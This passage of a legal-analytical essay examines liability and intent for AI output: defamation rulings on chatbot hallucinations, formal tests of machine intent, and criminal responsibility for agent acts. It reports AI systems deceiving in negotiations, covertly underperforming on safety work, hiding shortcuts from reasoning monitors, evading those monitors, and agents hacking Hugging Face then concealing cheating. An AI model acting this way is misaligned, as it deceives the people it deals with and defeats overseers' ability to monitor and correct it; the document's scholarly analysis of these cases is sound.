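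To show negligence, Walters relied on OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Cason answered, in a passage Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that this would amount to strict liability. Under that standard, OpenAI could not run a language model without being liable for every error, however much care it took to reduce them. Walters needed evidence that OpenAI had fallen short of reasonable care, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that he offered no deposition testimony, documents or expert report.

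Cason also found that Walters was a public figure because of his radio audience and his prominence as a commentator. He therefore had to show by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or likely to be false. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), she held that a claimant who couldn't prove ordinary negligence couldn't meet this more demanding standard either.

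The ruling on fault depends on the same distinction between general and specific knowledge as the case of the manager whose agent lies in 5% of negotiations. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts, but there was no evidence that anyone there knew it had invented this one. If general knowledge were enough for malice, every false answer about a public figure would be malicious. But if only specific knowledge counts, a company whose system writes to millions of people without supervision will almost never have it until somebody complains, so public figures would have little protection against the first false answer, however damaging it was.

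Cason also ruled against Walters on the ground that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. Walters's lawyers had objected in a brief that this would protect "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" (quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025). Their objection has some force, since people do believe gossip that comes with a disclaimer. But the holding concerned a journalist who had the real complaint and doubted the answer from the start. It gives little guidance on a case where an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant and believes the answer.

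Publication is also unsettled. Defamation requires someone to communicate the statement to a third party, and Benesch, a law firm, asks who does so when a chatbot writes something defamatory only because a user prompted it. It could be the platform, the user or nobody. Google raised a related point in November 2025, when it asked a court to dismiss a defamation suit that a claimant named Starbuck had brought over answers from Google's AI products. According to Mind Matters (2025), Google wanted to know whether users had asked leading questions and why they were asking about Starbuck at all.

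### Answers that belong to the company

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt claimed $880 after the airline refused a refund. Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and while looking for flights, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page that stated the opposite rule, but Moffatt didn't open it.

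The tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement and reliance on it, but doesn't require anyone to have known the statement was false. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ruled in Moffatt's favor.

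The tribunal found carelessness without needing to examine anyone's state of mind. That finding was easier to reach than in Georgia because a company that publishes the right rule on one page can check whether its chatbot gives the same rule. In the Georgia case, no single page held the correct answer to every question a user might ask. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, and it is weak authority for claims more complicated than a refund. It does show that negligence law sometimes compensates purely financial loss caused by relying on a careless statement.

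A German court went further in 2026. That January, people who searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. It affirmed that the publisher had a reputation for dubious practices and linked it to companies that ran subscription traps. None of the sources beside the summary made that connection, and the first one listed didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and its parent company emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and pointed them to an online form. A similar summary appeared on 10 February.

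The claimants asked for an injunction, which German courts can grant without proof of intent or carelessness. Knowledge still mattered, because they had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that Google was a direct interferer because the summaries were its own content rather than search results. The court therefore didn't have to find that anyone at Google knew the statements were false.

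PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons for denying Google the privilege. The summaries used their own wording and structure, and they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The victims also had nobody else to sue, since the websites had never made those claims. Google could have compared each summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained.

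Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly. The Munich judges replied that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that a summary would lose most of its usefulness if users had to verify it link by link. Their reasoning conflicts with the Georgia ruling, partly because the facts differed. Cason was considering one sceptical journalist who had seen repeated warnings, while nothing in the Munich summaries indicated that they might be unreliable.

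The absence of a mind also helped OpenAI in Georgia but hurt Google in Munich. Walters lost ground against OpenAI because he couldn't show that anyone had known the accusation was false. German law protects even badly founded opinions, but the Munich judges gave less weight to one that an algorithm had produced, since it expressed nobody's conviction.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on a claim about a debt collection agency, which the judges thought too mild to require Google to prove it true, and on a statement that appeared in neither summary. Security Management (2026) reported that Google would appeal. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the case before it because the summary was not false.

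### English law without an English case

England has no comparable decision. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement doesn't bind judges, though English courts have adopted earlier ones, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out.

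Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The Taskforce expects a court to hold a business responsible for a chatbot's statements if the business presents the chatbot as speaking for it or implies that the statements are correct. That would cover Air Canada. Someone who only passes on AI output, labelled as such and without claiming to know whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

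Deceit, the English tort closest to fraud, is much harder to prove. The Taskforce would require the developer or user to have intended the false output or been reckless about its truth, and to have intended someone to believe it. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* describes the required knowledge as that of the statement's "parameters", which suggests that a person need not have foreseen the exact words. A manager who chose the purchasing agent because it bluffs would be liable even without having thought of a 15% discount, but one who never opened the logs probably would not. The supplier couldn't rely on vicarious liability instead, because the Taskforce rules it out for an AI system's own acts.

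Liability for defamation depends on who counts as the publisher. In its draft, the Taskforce asked whether the creator of an autonomous system was a "primary" publisher, who creates defamatory material, or a "secondary" one, who spreads it and has some statutory protection. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the test in the final version is instead whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to meet that test if they review the output before it appears, or deliberately use AI to publish to the public in the course of business.

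The point about review gives companies a reason not to check their output, since checking exposes them to a risk that a less careful company might avoid. A news site gains nothing by skipping the check, because it is using AI to publish anyway. The incentive is more worrying when chatbots answer one customer at a time, because it is less clear that anyone has authorised a particular statement.

### Choosing between the programmer, the company and no mind at all

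The Singapore Court of Appeal looked to the programmer's state of mind, an approach with the advantage that nobody is held liable for a state of mind that no human had. It works when a person chose the machine's response or later found out about it. When the machine learned the behaviour, courts will often find that no person had the relevant knowledge, and the victim then bears the loss. In the hinge case, the supplier would need to show that the developer trained the agent to bluff or that the manager had discovered the bluffing.

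Treating the output as the company's own establishes who made the statement, but not what the speaker knew. If the false quote counts as the furniture maker's own words, the supplier can sue the company, but the company can reply that nobody there knew the quote was false. That reply would defeat a fraud claim but not a claim like Moffatt's, which requires only carelessness. However, a court may be less willing to protect a supplier that relied on a buyer's bargaining talk than a customer who relied on an airline.

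The remaining option is to drop the mental element altogether. Cason objects that no company could then afford to offer a language model, which is a serious worry when the remedy is damages. The objection is much weaker for the remedy in Munich, where Google only had to stop repeating claims that it could check against its own sources. Mance would likewise have reversed a windfall without making B2C2 pay for any harm. It seems reasonable to require more proof of a guilty mind for damages or punishment than for an order that only corrects or undoes something. The results so far are compatible with that approach, but no court has adopted it as a rule.

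English courts can set aside a contract induced by a false statement even when the speaker believed it was true, provided the parties can still return what they exchanged. If the quote counts as the furniture maker's statement, the hinge supplier might be able to undo the sale without proving what anybody knew, as long as the 40,000 hinges are still in their boxes.

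## Can intent in an AI system be defined and tested?

The purchasing agent's false quote lowered the price of the hinges, but that alone doesn't show that the agent sent it for that purpose. Ascribing intent to the agent requires a way to tell its purposes from side effects. Computer scientists have written definitions of intent that are precise enough to calculate with, but according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a consensus definition remains an open problem. Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt at a definition "the road to hell" in a well-known book on multi-agent systems.

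### Results that give the agent a reason

The leading definitions of intent share a counterfactual idea. An agent intends a result when, if the result were going to happen anyway, the agent would have no reason to act as it did.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state this idea in terms of a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They assume that the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a payoff to each outcome, and that it picks the action with the highest expected payoff. To find out whether the agent intended a result of action *a*, an analyst calculates the expected payoff of *a*. The analyst then supposes that the agent takes another action, *a′*, but fixes the result at whatever *a* would have produced. The result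 passes the test if *a′* is now at least as good:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as under a)

EU is the expected payoff, and O is a result or a set of results. The agent intends to affect everything in a set that passes, provided the set is minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it passes.

In a simplified version of the hinge negotiation, the agent can bluff or accept the supplier's price. If it bluffs, the supplier believes the false quote and cuts its price. Reworking the offer takes the supplier's only salesperson the afternoon, so a rival furniture maker's order goes out a day late. The discount is worth 90 points to the agent, and the time saved by accepting the supplier's price is worth 10. The rival's delay is worth 0 points. For now, the bluff always works and always causes the delay.

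Bluffing is worth 90 and accepting is worth 10, so the agent bluffs. If the discount were guaranteed, accepting would be worth 100, and the agent would have no reason to bluff. It therefore intends the discount. If only the delay were guaranteed, accepting would still be worth 10 and the agent would still bluff, so it doesn't intend the delay.

Now suppose that training has also rewarded the agent for trouble at rival firms, so the delay has some value to it.

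| Value of the delay | Bluff | Accept, discount guaranteed | Accept, discount and delay guaranteed | Does the agent intend the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 | No |
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 105 | No, though it gains from the delay |
| 30 | 120 | 100 | 130 | Yes |

When the delay is worth 30 points, guaranteeing only the discount doesn't stop the bluff. Guaranteeing only the delay doesn't stop it either, because accepting is then worth only 40. Guaranteeing both does, so the agent intends both. When the delay is worth 5, the discount alone is enough reason to bluff, and the delay is a bonus. The dividing line is 10 points, the value of the time that accepting would save.

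The test also covers the means an agent uses to reach its goal. If the supplier already believed that a rival had offered less, it would cut its price without a bluff, and the agent would do better by accepting. So the agent intends the supplier to believe the quote, which is close to the intended reliance that a fraud claim requires.

Whether an agent is found to have intended an outcome can depend on who builds the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has one variable for the collision and another for the man's death, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. The same problem arises in the hinge supplier's case, because its $90,000 loss is also the furniture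 maker's $90,000 saving. An expert who models the loss and the saving as one event will find that the agent intended the loss, while an expert who models them separately will find that it didn't. The finding also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Someone who takes one of two jobs that each pay $1,000 intends to earn the money if the alternative is no job, but not if it is the other job.

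### Results that the agent only foresees

Criminal courts have to consider more than what the agent wanted. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, takes an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. A plane's owner plants a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on the plane will die if it explodes. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the owner doesn't intend the deaths, because the owner would still have a reason to plant the bomb if the deaths were guaranteed to happen anyway. English law covers such cases with oblique intent, the rule about virtually certain results, which *R v Woollin* applies to murder.

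Ashton turns the rule into a probability threshold. Let G be a result that the agent directly intends, S a separate side effect, and C a number between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends S if, by its own estimate, either of these is true:

Pr(S | a) > C

Pr(S | a and G) > C

Ashton doesn't set a value for C, the probability threshold for oblique intent. If C is 95% and the purchasing agent puts the probability of the rival's delay at 98%, the agent obliquely intends the delay even though it gains nothing from it. If the agent puts the probability at 20% whether or not the bluff works, it intends the delay neither directly nor obliquely, although a person in that position might be reckless.

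The second inequality covers plans that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose the agent expects the bluff to work only one time in ten, but is sure that the delay will follow if it does. The delay then has a probability of only 10%, but the agent obliquely intends it because it is certain if the plan succeeds. In Ashton's version, the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, and without this rule the bomber could avoid a finding of intent by using unreliable equipment.

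This definition doesn't require anyone to know the agent's payoffs, which should make it easier to use in court. How the expert draws the model also matters less, since a near-certain loss counts whether or not it has a separate variable. But the definition also covers a surgeon who has to cut a patient open to save their life. Ashton accepts that another part of the law has to excuse the surgeon.

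Ashton's definition of direct intent is less successful. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. An agent aims at a result if it wanted the result, or if it passed over an action that it expected to be less likely to cause it. Nearly every foreseen harm meets the second of these tests. The bomber would directly intend the passengers' deaths because he could have stayed at home, which was less likely to kill them, so oblique intent would no longer be a separate category. The definition also doesn't require the result to be likely, so delaying the rival's order would count as directly intended even if the risk of delay was only 5%.

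Ashton defends the condition as describing how courts infer aims from conduct, and gives the example of someone who fires a gun at another person's head. The example is convincing because the harm is almost certain, rather than because a safer alternative existed.

### Changing one fact and running the system again

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, under which an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best one the agent thinks possible. Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends addictive shows to keep people watching. Its best possible outcome is a user who falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. By the 2018 definition, the program intends people to watch only in the case it can't influence, which is backwards. Ward and colleagues therefore hold a result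 fixed only in the circumstances where it gives the agent a reason to act, so an agent can't intend something it doesn't believe it can affect.

They also offer a version for systems whose payoffs nobody knows. A tester runs the system, then guarantees the suspected result and runs it again. If the behaviour changes, the system intended the result. In symbols,

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed)

where M is the environment, Γ(M) is the way the system behaves in it, and Y is a minimal set of results, as before. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the payoff-based definition if the agent always behaves optimally, however the environment changes, and only changes its behaviour for a strict gain. They argue that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, came close enough for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption.

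Their clearest example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Its developers had rewarded it for collecting the coin, but the agent didn't intend to collect it. This is a reason for caution about Mukherjee and Chang's proposal that courts infer a system's purpose partly from its reward function. A reward function is good evidence of what the developer wanted, but weaker evidence of what the system learned to pursue.

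Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 for intent by changing the prompt. In the first version, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

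Another test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the word made it put more weight on avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence gave the model new information as well as guaranteeing a result. An expert who tested the purchasing agent by telling it that the supplier had already cut its price would run the same risk.

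### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on signs of purpose that courts already recognise in people. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system despite missing software packages, a lack of permission to open files, clashing network ports, and settings that became corrupted partway through. They varied the order and severity of these failures across fifty trials. The agent almost never simply repeated a failed command. It often referred to earlier failures and tried something different, sometimes switching to another programming language. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than when the failures were mild, apparently because small repairs would not work and it had to start again.

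The agent did not switch to another goal in any of the trials. When it gave up, it reported what had blocked it instead of building something easier. Gervais and Nay count this as goal persistence, one of their five factors.

The goal came from the prompt, though, and the experiment didn't tempt the agent with another one. A simple script that halts with an error message never changes its goal either. The agent differs from the script in the variety of means it tried, and that is good evidence that it was steering towards a working server. It isn't evidence that the agent had any purpose of its own. When a burglar tries the door, then the window, then the skylight, the persistence counts against the burglar because the burglar chose to get in. Here, a person chose the goal. An experiment on the agent's own aims would have to set the prompt against something else that the agent had learned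 to pursue. (Fifty trials without a switch are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.)

The other experiment is closer to the hinge case. It ran one hundred negotiations over a software licence between two agents. One agent had to minimise cost, keep its options flexible and get access to the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents wrote contract terms that nobody had given them, opened with extreme offers, and claimed budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

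The prompts again supplied the goals but not the deception, so these negotiations are better evidence about the agents than the server trials are. Still, Gervais and Nay don't describe the comparison that would test intent directly, which is to tell the buying agent that the seller has already accepted its price and see whether it still claims the invented budget limit.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, under controlled conditions, and that their results don't represent all AI systems or establish moral agency. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They present this as another sign of autonomy, but it is also a reason for people to check the transcripts, because a program made the first judgments about what counted as a new strategy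 or a change of goal.

### What could serve as evidence of purpose

Matched tasks, which differ in one respect only, are the practical form of Ward and colleagues' test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt presented coding work as safety research, against about 16% when it presented matched work as research on making models more capable. A gap like that is evidence that the description affected the model's work. It doesn't identify a result that the model was trying to bring about, and for that a tester would have to guarantee the suspected result and see whether the gap closed. (A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.)

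A model's written reasoning can suggest which result to check for intent. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". The model wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, steered the user towards that word, and changed its approach once the user had said it. Because its stated plan matched its conduct, the two together are better evidence of intent than either alone.

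That match depends partly on how the developer trained the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer can therefore damage this evidence by accident, so a court should find out whether training ever penalised the model's written reasoning before it relies on a clean log.

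The evidence may also be getting weaker. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests where they were instructed to, though it saw no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In its safety documentation, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading this reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, said that the ability to monitor this reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to Transformer, an AI news publication.

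The obvious substitute is evidence from a model's internal computations. Ashton thought courts would have an advantage with algorithms because people can look inside them, but warned that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions. In the explosives example, internal evidence could show whether GPT-4 had recognised the French instructions before the user named C-4. In the hinge case, researchers might find an internal signal that marks the rival quote as false. They would then have to alter the signal and see whether the agent still sent the quote, because a model can represent a fact without using it in its decision.

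### Predicting conduct and justifying blame

A thermostat passes Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intent. It leaves the boiler off if something else is certain to keep the room warm, so by their definition it intends to warm the room. They accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems and think it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent. This breadth does little harm when predicting behaviour, since anyone who knows what a thermostat is regulating can tell what it will do next. It matters more when assigning blame, because a system can meet the definition, as a thermostat does, without being something anyone would blame.

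*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that to be morally responsible for something, an agent must not only play a part in causing it but also act on reasons and commitments and be able to recognise its actions as its own. Gervais and Nay's comparison with companies works well for deciding who should bear a loss, but it doesn't justify blaming the system, and they don't propose to.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention. The degree of blameworthiness depends on how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have, and it falls if the alternative would have placed a greater burden on the agent. If bluffing makes the rival's delay 98% likely and accepting makes it 3% likely, with no extra burden, the score is 0.95, even though the agent doesn't intend the delay. They would also replace the agent's own probabilities with better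 ones where appropriate. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, but the driver's blame should reflect the real risk. This adds the objective standard of negligence, which their definition of intention leaves out.

The score can also be zero for a result that the agent intends. In one of their examples, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, another man, Black, would have tried to make him kill Smith some other way. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the death is zero even though he intended it. No criminal court would acquit a poisoner on that ground, so the score is a poor guide to guilt.

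Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure intent for a different purpose, to decide how closely people should supervise a system. Evaluators would score purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence from 0 to 4, and the average would place the system on one of five levels. They say the test is not yet validated and that systems could game it. The average can also hide a very low score on one component. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2 and reaches the second-highest level, even though it anticipates none of the harm it does. And because the score describes a system in general, it can't establish whether the purchasing agent intended this particular lie.

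*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) assigns blame to people, graded by what each intended, knew or should have known. It discusses an operator who disabled a model's safety controls and told it only to score well on a security benchmark. The model then hacked another company because that was the fastest way to score well. The paper compares the chain of responsibility to the one that applies when a child or a domestic animal causes harm. This comparison helps show who should answer for the hack, but it does little to show that the operator intended it, because the law doesn't treat a dog's owner as having intended the dog's bite.

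A test that only predicts an agent's behaviour can still change what people are to blame for. The manager who knew that the agent lied in 5% of negotiations probably knew too little to intend a lie to the hinge supplier. The furniture maker's engineers might instead have run matched negotiations and found that the agent invents a rival quote whenever a supplier refuses its first offer, and stops as soon as the supplier gives way. A manager who had read that result and left the agent running after the hinge supplier refused would have known that the agent was about to lie to that supplier.

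## Who is guilty when an AI system does the act?

A civil court can make the furniture maker repay the hinge supplier without deciding that anyone there deserves punishment, but a criminal court has to decide whether someone does. For most crimes, the defendant must have had a guilty mind at the time of their own conduct. If the purchasing agent used the password on Tuesday and the manager learned of it on Friday, the manager's knowledge came too late for that login, though it would count towards the next one.

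In July 2026 the same difficulty arose on a much larger scale. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, and some 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, told senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee", the published accounts would read like an indictment that included a confession. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone, or even suggested it.

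### Using the machine as a tool

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sorts cases in which an AI system does the act into three models of liability. The models can overlap, so a court could in principle convict both a machine and its user.

| Model | Role of the machine | Who is guilty | The false quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetration via another | An innocent agent, like a child whom an adult sends to steal | The programmer or user who meant the crime to happen | The manager, if the manager wanted the supplier deceived |
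| Natural and probable consequence | It does something criminal that nobody planned | The programmer or user who should have foreseen it | The developer or manager, but only if carelessness is enough for the crime |
| Direct liability | It meets every element of the crime itself | The machine, along with any guilty human | The agent |

The manager only typed an instruction, but under the old doctrine of perpetration via another, the law can treat an innocent agent's conduct as the conduct of whoever used it. That supplies the guilty act, but the guilty mind still has to be the manager's own. For fraud, a prosecutor must prove that the manager wanted the agent to deceive the supplier. For the login, the relevant law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, which punishes access without authorisation. Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to be ready to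 prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. A manager who asked for the lowest price and never thought about passwords didn't know those facts.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks the comparison with an innocent agent is unnecessary because an AI system is itself an instrument. The human who uses it is therefore a direct perpetrator, like someone who pulls a trigger. Coco concedes that the distinction matters little, since the human is a perpetrator either way. Treating the human as a direct perpetrator could still spare American prosecutors an argument, because the *Model Penal Code*'s rule on innocent agents covers someone who causes an innocent or irresponsible *person* to act, and software is not a person.

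### Helping a user commit a crime

An accomplice has to help with somebody's crime. If the agent can't commit a crime, nobody can be its accomplice, so complicity matters only when a human user is guilty and someone else, such as the developer, helped. Suppose the manager did choose the agent because it bluffs. To convict the developer too, the prosecutor would have to show that the developer acted with the purpose of making the fraud succeed. Knowing that some customers will misuse a product is generally not enough, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers.

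Two American prosecutions illustrate the difference. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, rewrote prostitution ads to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The charge was facilitating prostitution, not complicity, but it required a similar purpose. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial without saying why, so it is weak authority, though the judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove intent.

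A developer that sells the same purchasing agent to every kind of business is in roughly FedEx's position, even if it knows that a few customers like the agent's lies. It would look much more like Backpage if it added a setting for invented quotes and advised customers on how to keep suppliers from noticing.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

When an AI system does a criminal act, usually no person wanted the crime. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that the law's tests of intent then fail if the model is opaque. Courts can infer what people wanted from the instructions they wrote in an ordinary program. But a model that learned from data may reach its goal in ways that neither its developer nor its user could predict or can explain afterwards, so its conduct reveals little about what either of them wanted. Bathaee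 would keep the ordinary tests where a system is transparent or a human supervises it closely, and relax them as systems become more opaque and autonomous.

One reply is that the prosecutor can ignore the model's reasoning and ask whether a person was reckless in deciding to deploy it. On this view, the model's opacity may even count against the defendant, who released it knowing that nobody could predict what it would do.

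The strength of that reply depends on how specific the warnings were. In *People v. Knoller*, a California woman kept two very large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. The dogs had been involved in about thirty earlier incidents, people had told her to muzzle them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. After appeals over the right test, the state's Supreme Court held that the charge required awareness of endangering another person's life, but not an intent to kill. Someone who knows only that AI is unpredictable is more like an owner who knows only that dogs sometimes bite.

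A jury may acquit a manufacturer even if the company had received specific warnings. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives had known about the design flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

The reply also works only for crimes that a person can commit recklessly. Homicide is one, but the *Model Penal Code* requires purpose for theft by deception. A manager who had occasionally seen the agent invent quotes and kept using it was reckless about the lie to the hinge supplier, but would not be guilty of that offence. Bathaee's argument therefore still largely holds for fraud but is much weaker for deaths and injuries.

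### The general and the school

Coco raises the same problem for war crimes. In Coco's example, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure to get results, the general dismisses concerns about these errors. The weapon misidentifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers. The general knew that the system could make this kind of mistake, but did not intend to attack a school.

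Whether that is a crime depends on which law applies. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a defendant ordinarily has to mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court has interpreted this to require a high degree of certainty, which a record of occasional errors doesn't establish. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less. For the war crime of attacking civilians, it followed a Red Cross commentary under which a person who accepts the possibility of the result acts wilfully. Coco thinks the general could be guilty under that rule.

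Ascribing intent to the weapon would not help the prosecutor at the stricter court, because the weapon had classified its target as an enemy compound. The number of strikes might help the prosecutor a little. Like the manager whose agent lies in 5% of negotiations, a general who orders hundreds of strikes can be almost certain of an error in at least one, and such an error will arguably occur in the ordinary course of events. But if the charge concerns the attack on the school, the general will answer that an error in that strike was unlikely.

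Coco expects that many cases will not be prosecuted because it is difficult to prove what a defendant knew about how a system was likely to behave, and discusses negligence as a possible way to fill the gap. International criminal law currently excludes negligence for most purposes. A developer whose weapon attacks civilians because of inadequate testing would usually escape conviction at an international court unless a prosecutor could show intent or recklessness.

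### Carelessness, danger and supervision

National criminal law punishes negligence only rarely, mostly when someone dies or is hurt. A manager who never opened the agent's logs might have been grossly careless, but a prosecutor would still have no crime of negligent fraud to charge.

Hallevy's model of natural and probable consequences would widen this liability. A programmer or user who was merely careless could be convicted only of a crime of negligence, but someone who planned one crime and got another would be treated more harshly. If the manager meant the agent to lie about a rival's price, and the agent also broke into the supplier's pricing system, the manager would be guilty of the break-in too if it was foreseeable. That convicts a person of an intentional crime for failing to foresee it. The manager deserves punishment for the lie, but did not choose the break-in by planning the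 lie.

Endangerment offences suit AI better because they punish the creation of a risk. The crime can be complete when a human decides to deploy the system, and a court can examine that person's state of mind at that point. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. The hinge negotiation put nobody in such danger. But if a similar agent had logged in to a hospital's systems, and its deployer had ignored reports of earlier break-ins, the prosecutor could charge the deployer even if every patient survived. The prosecutor would have to prove that the deployer was aware of a danger to people, not just to data.

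Failure to supervise is a crime only for someone with a legal duty to act. Coco gives the example of a user who realises that a system is behaving unlawfully, has a duty to stop it, and deliberately lets it run. International law also holds military commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, sometimes even if they did not know of the crimes but should have, but that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime.

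A few statutes hold executives to a stricter standard. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. That liability comes from food law, and ordinary fraud and hacking offences have no equivalent. Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 comes closer to covering fraud carried out by an AI system. Under the Act, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. But the prosecutor still has to prove that an associated person committed the fraud, so the Act may not cover a company whose software generated the false statement.

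A prosecutor who charges the furniture maker instead of the manager faces a similar obstacle in American courts, because no employee knew about the lie or the login. As in the *Bank of New England* case, the prosecutor could instead try to show that the company was flagrantly indifferent, here to plain warnings about the agent.

### Convicting the machine

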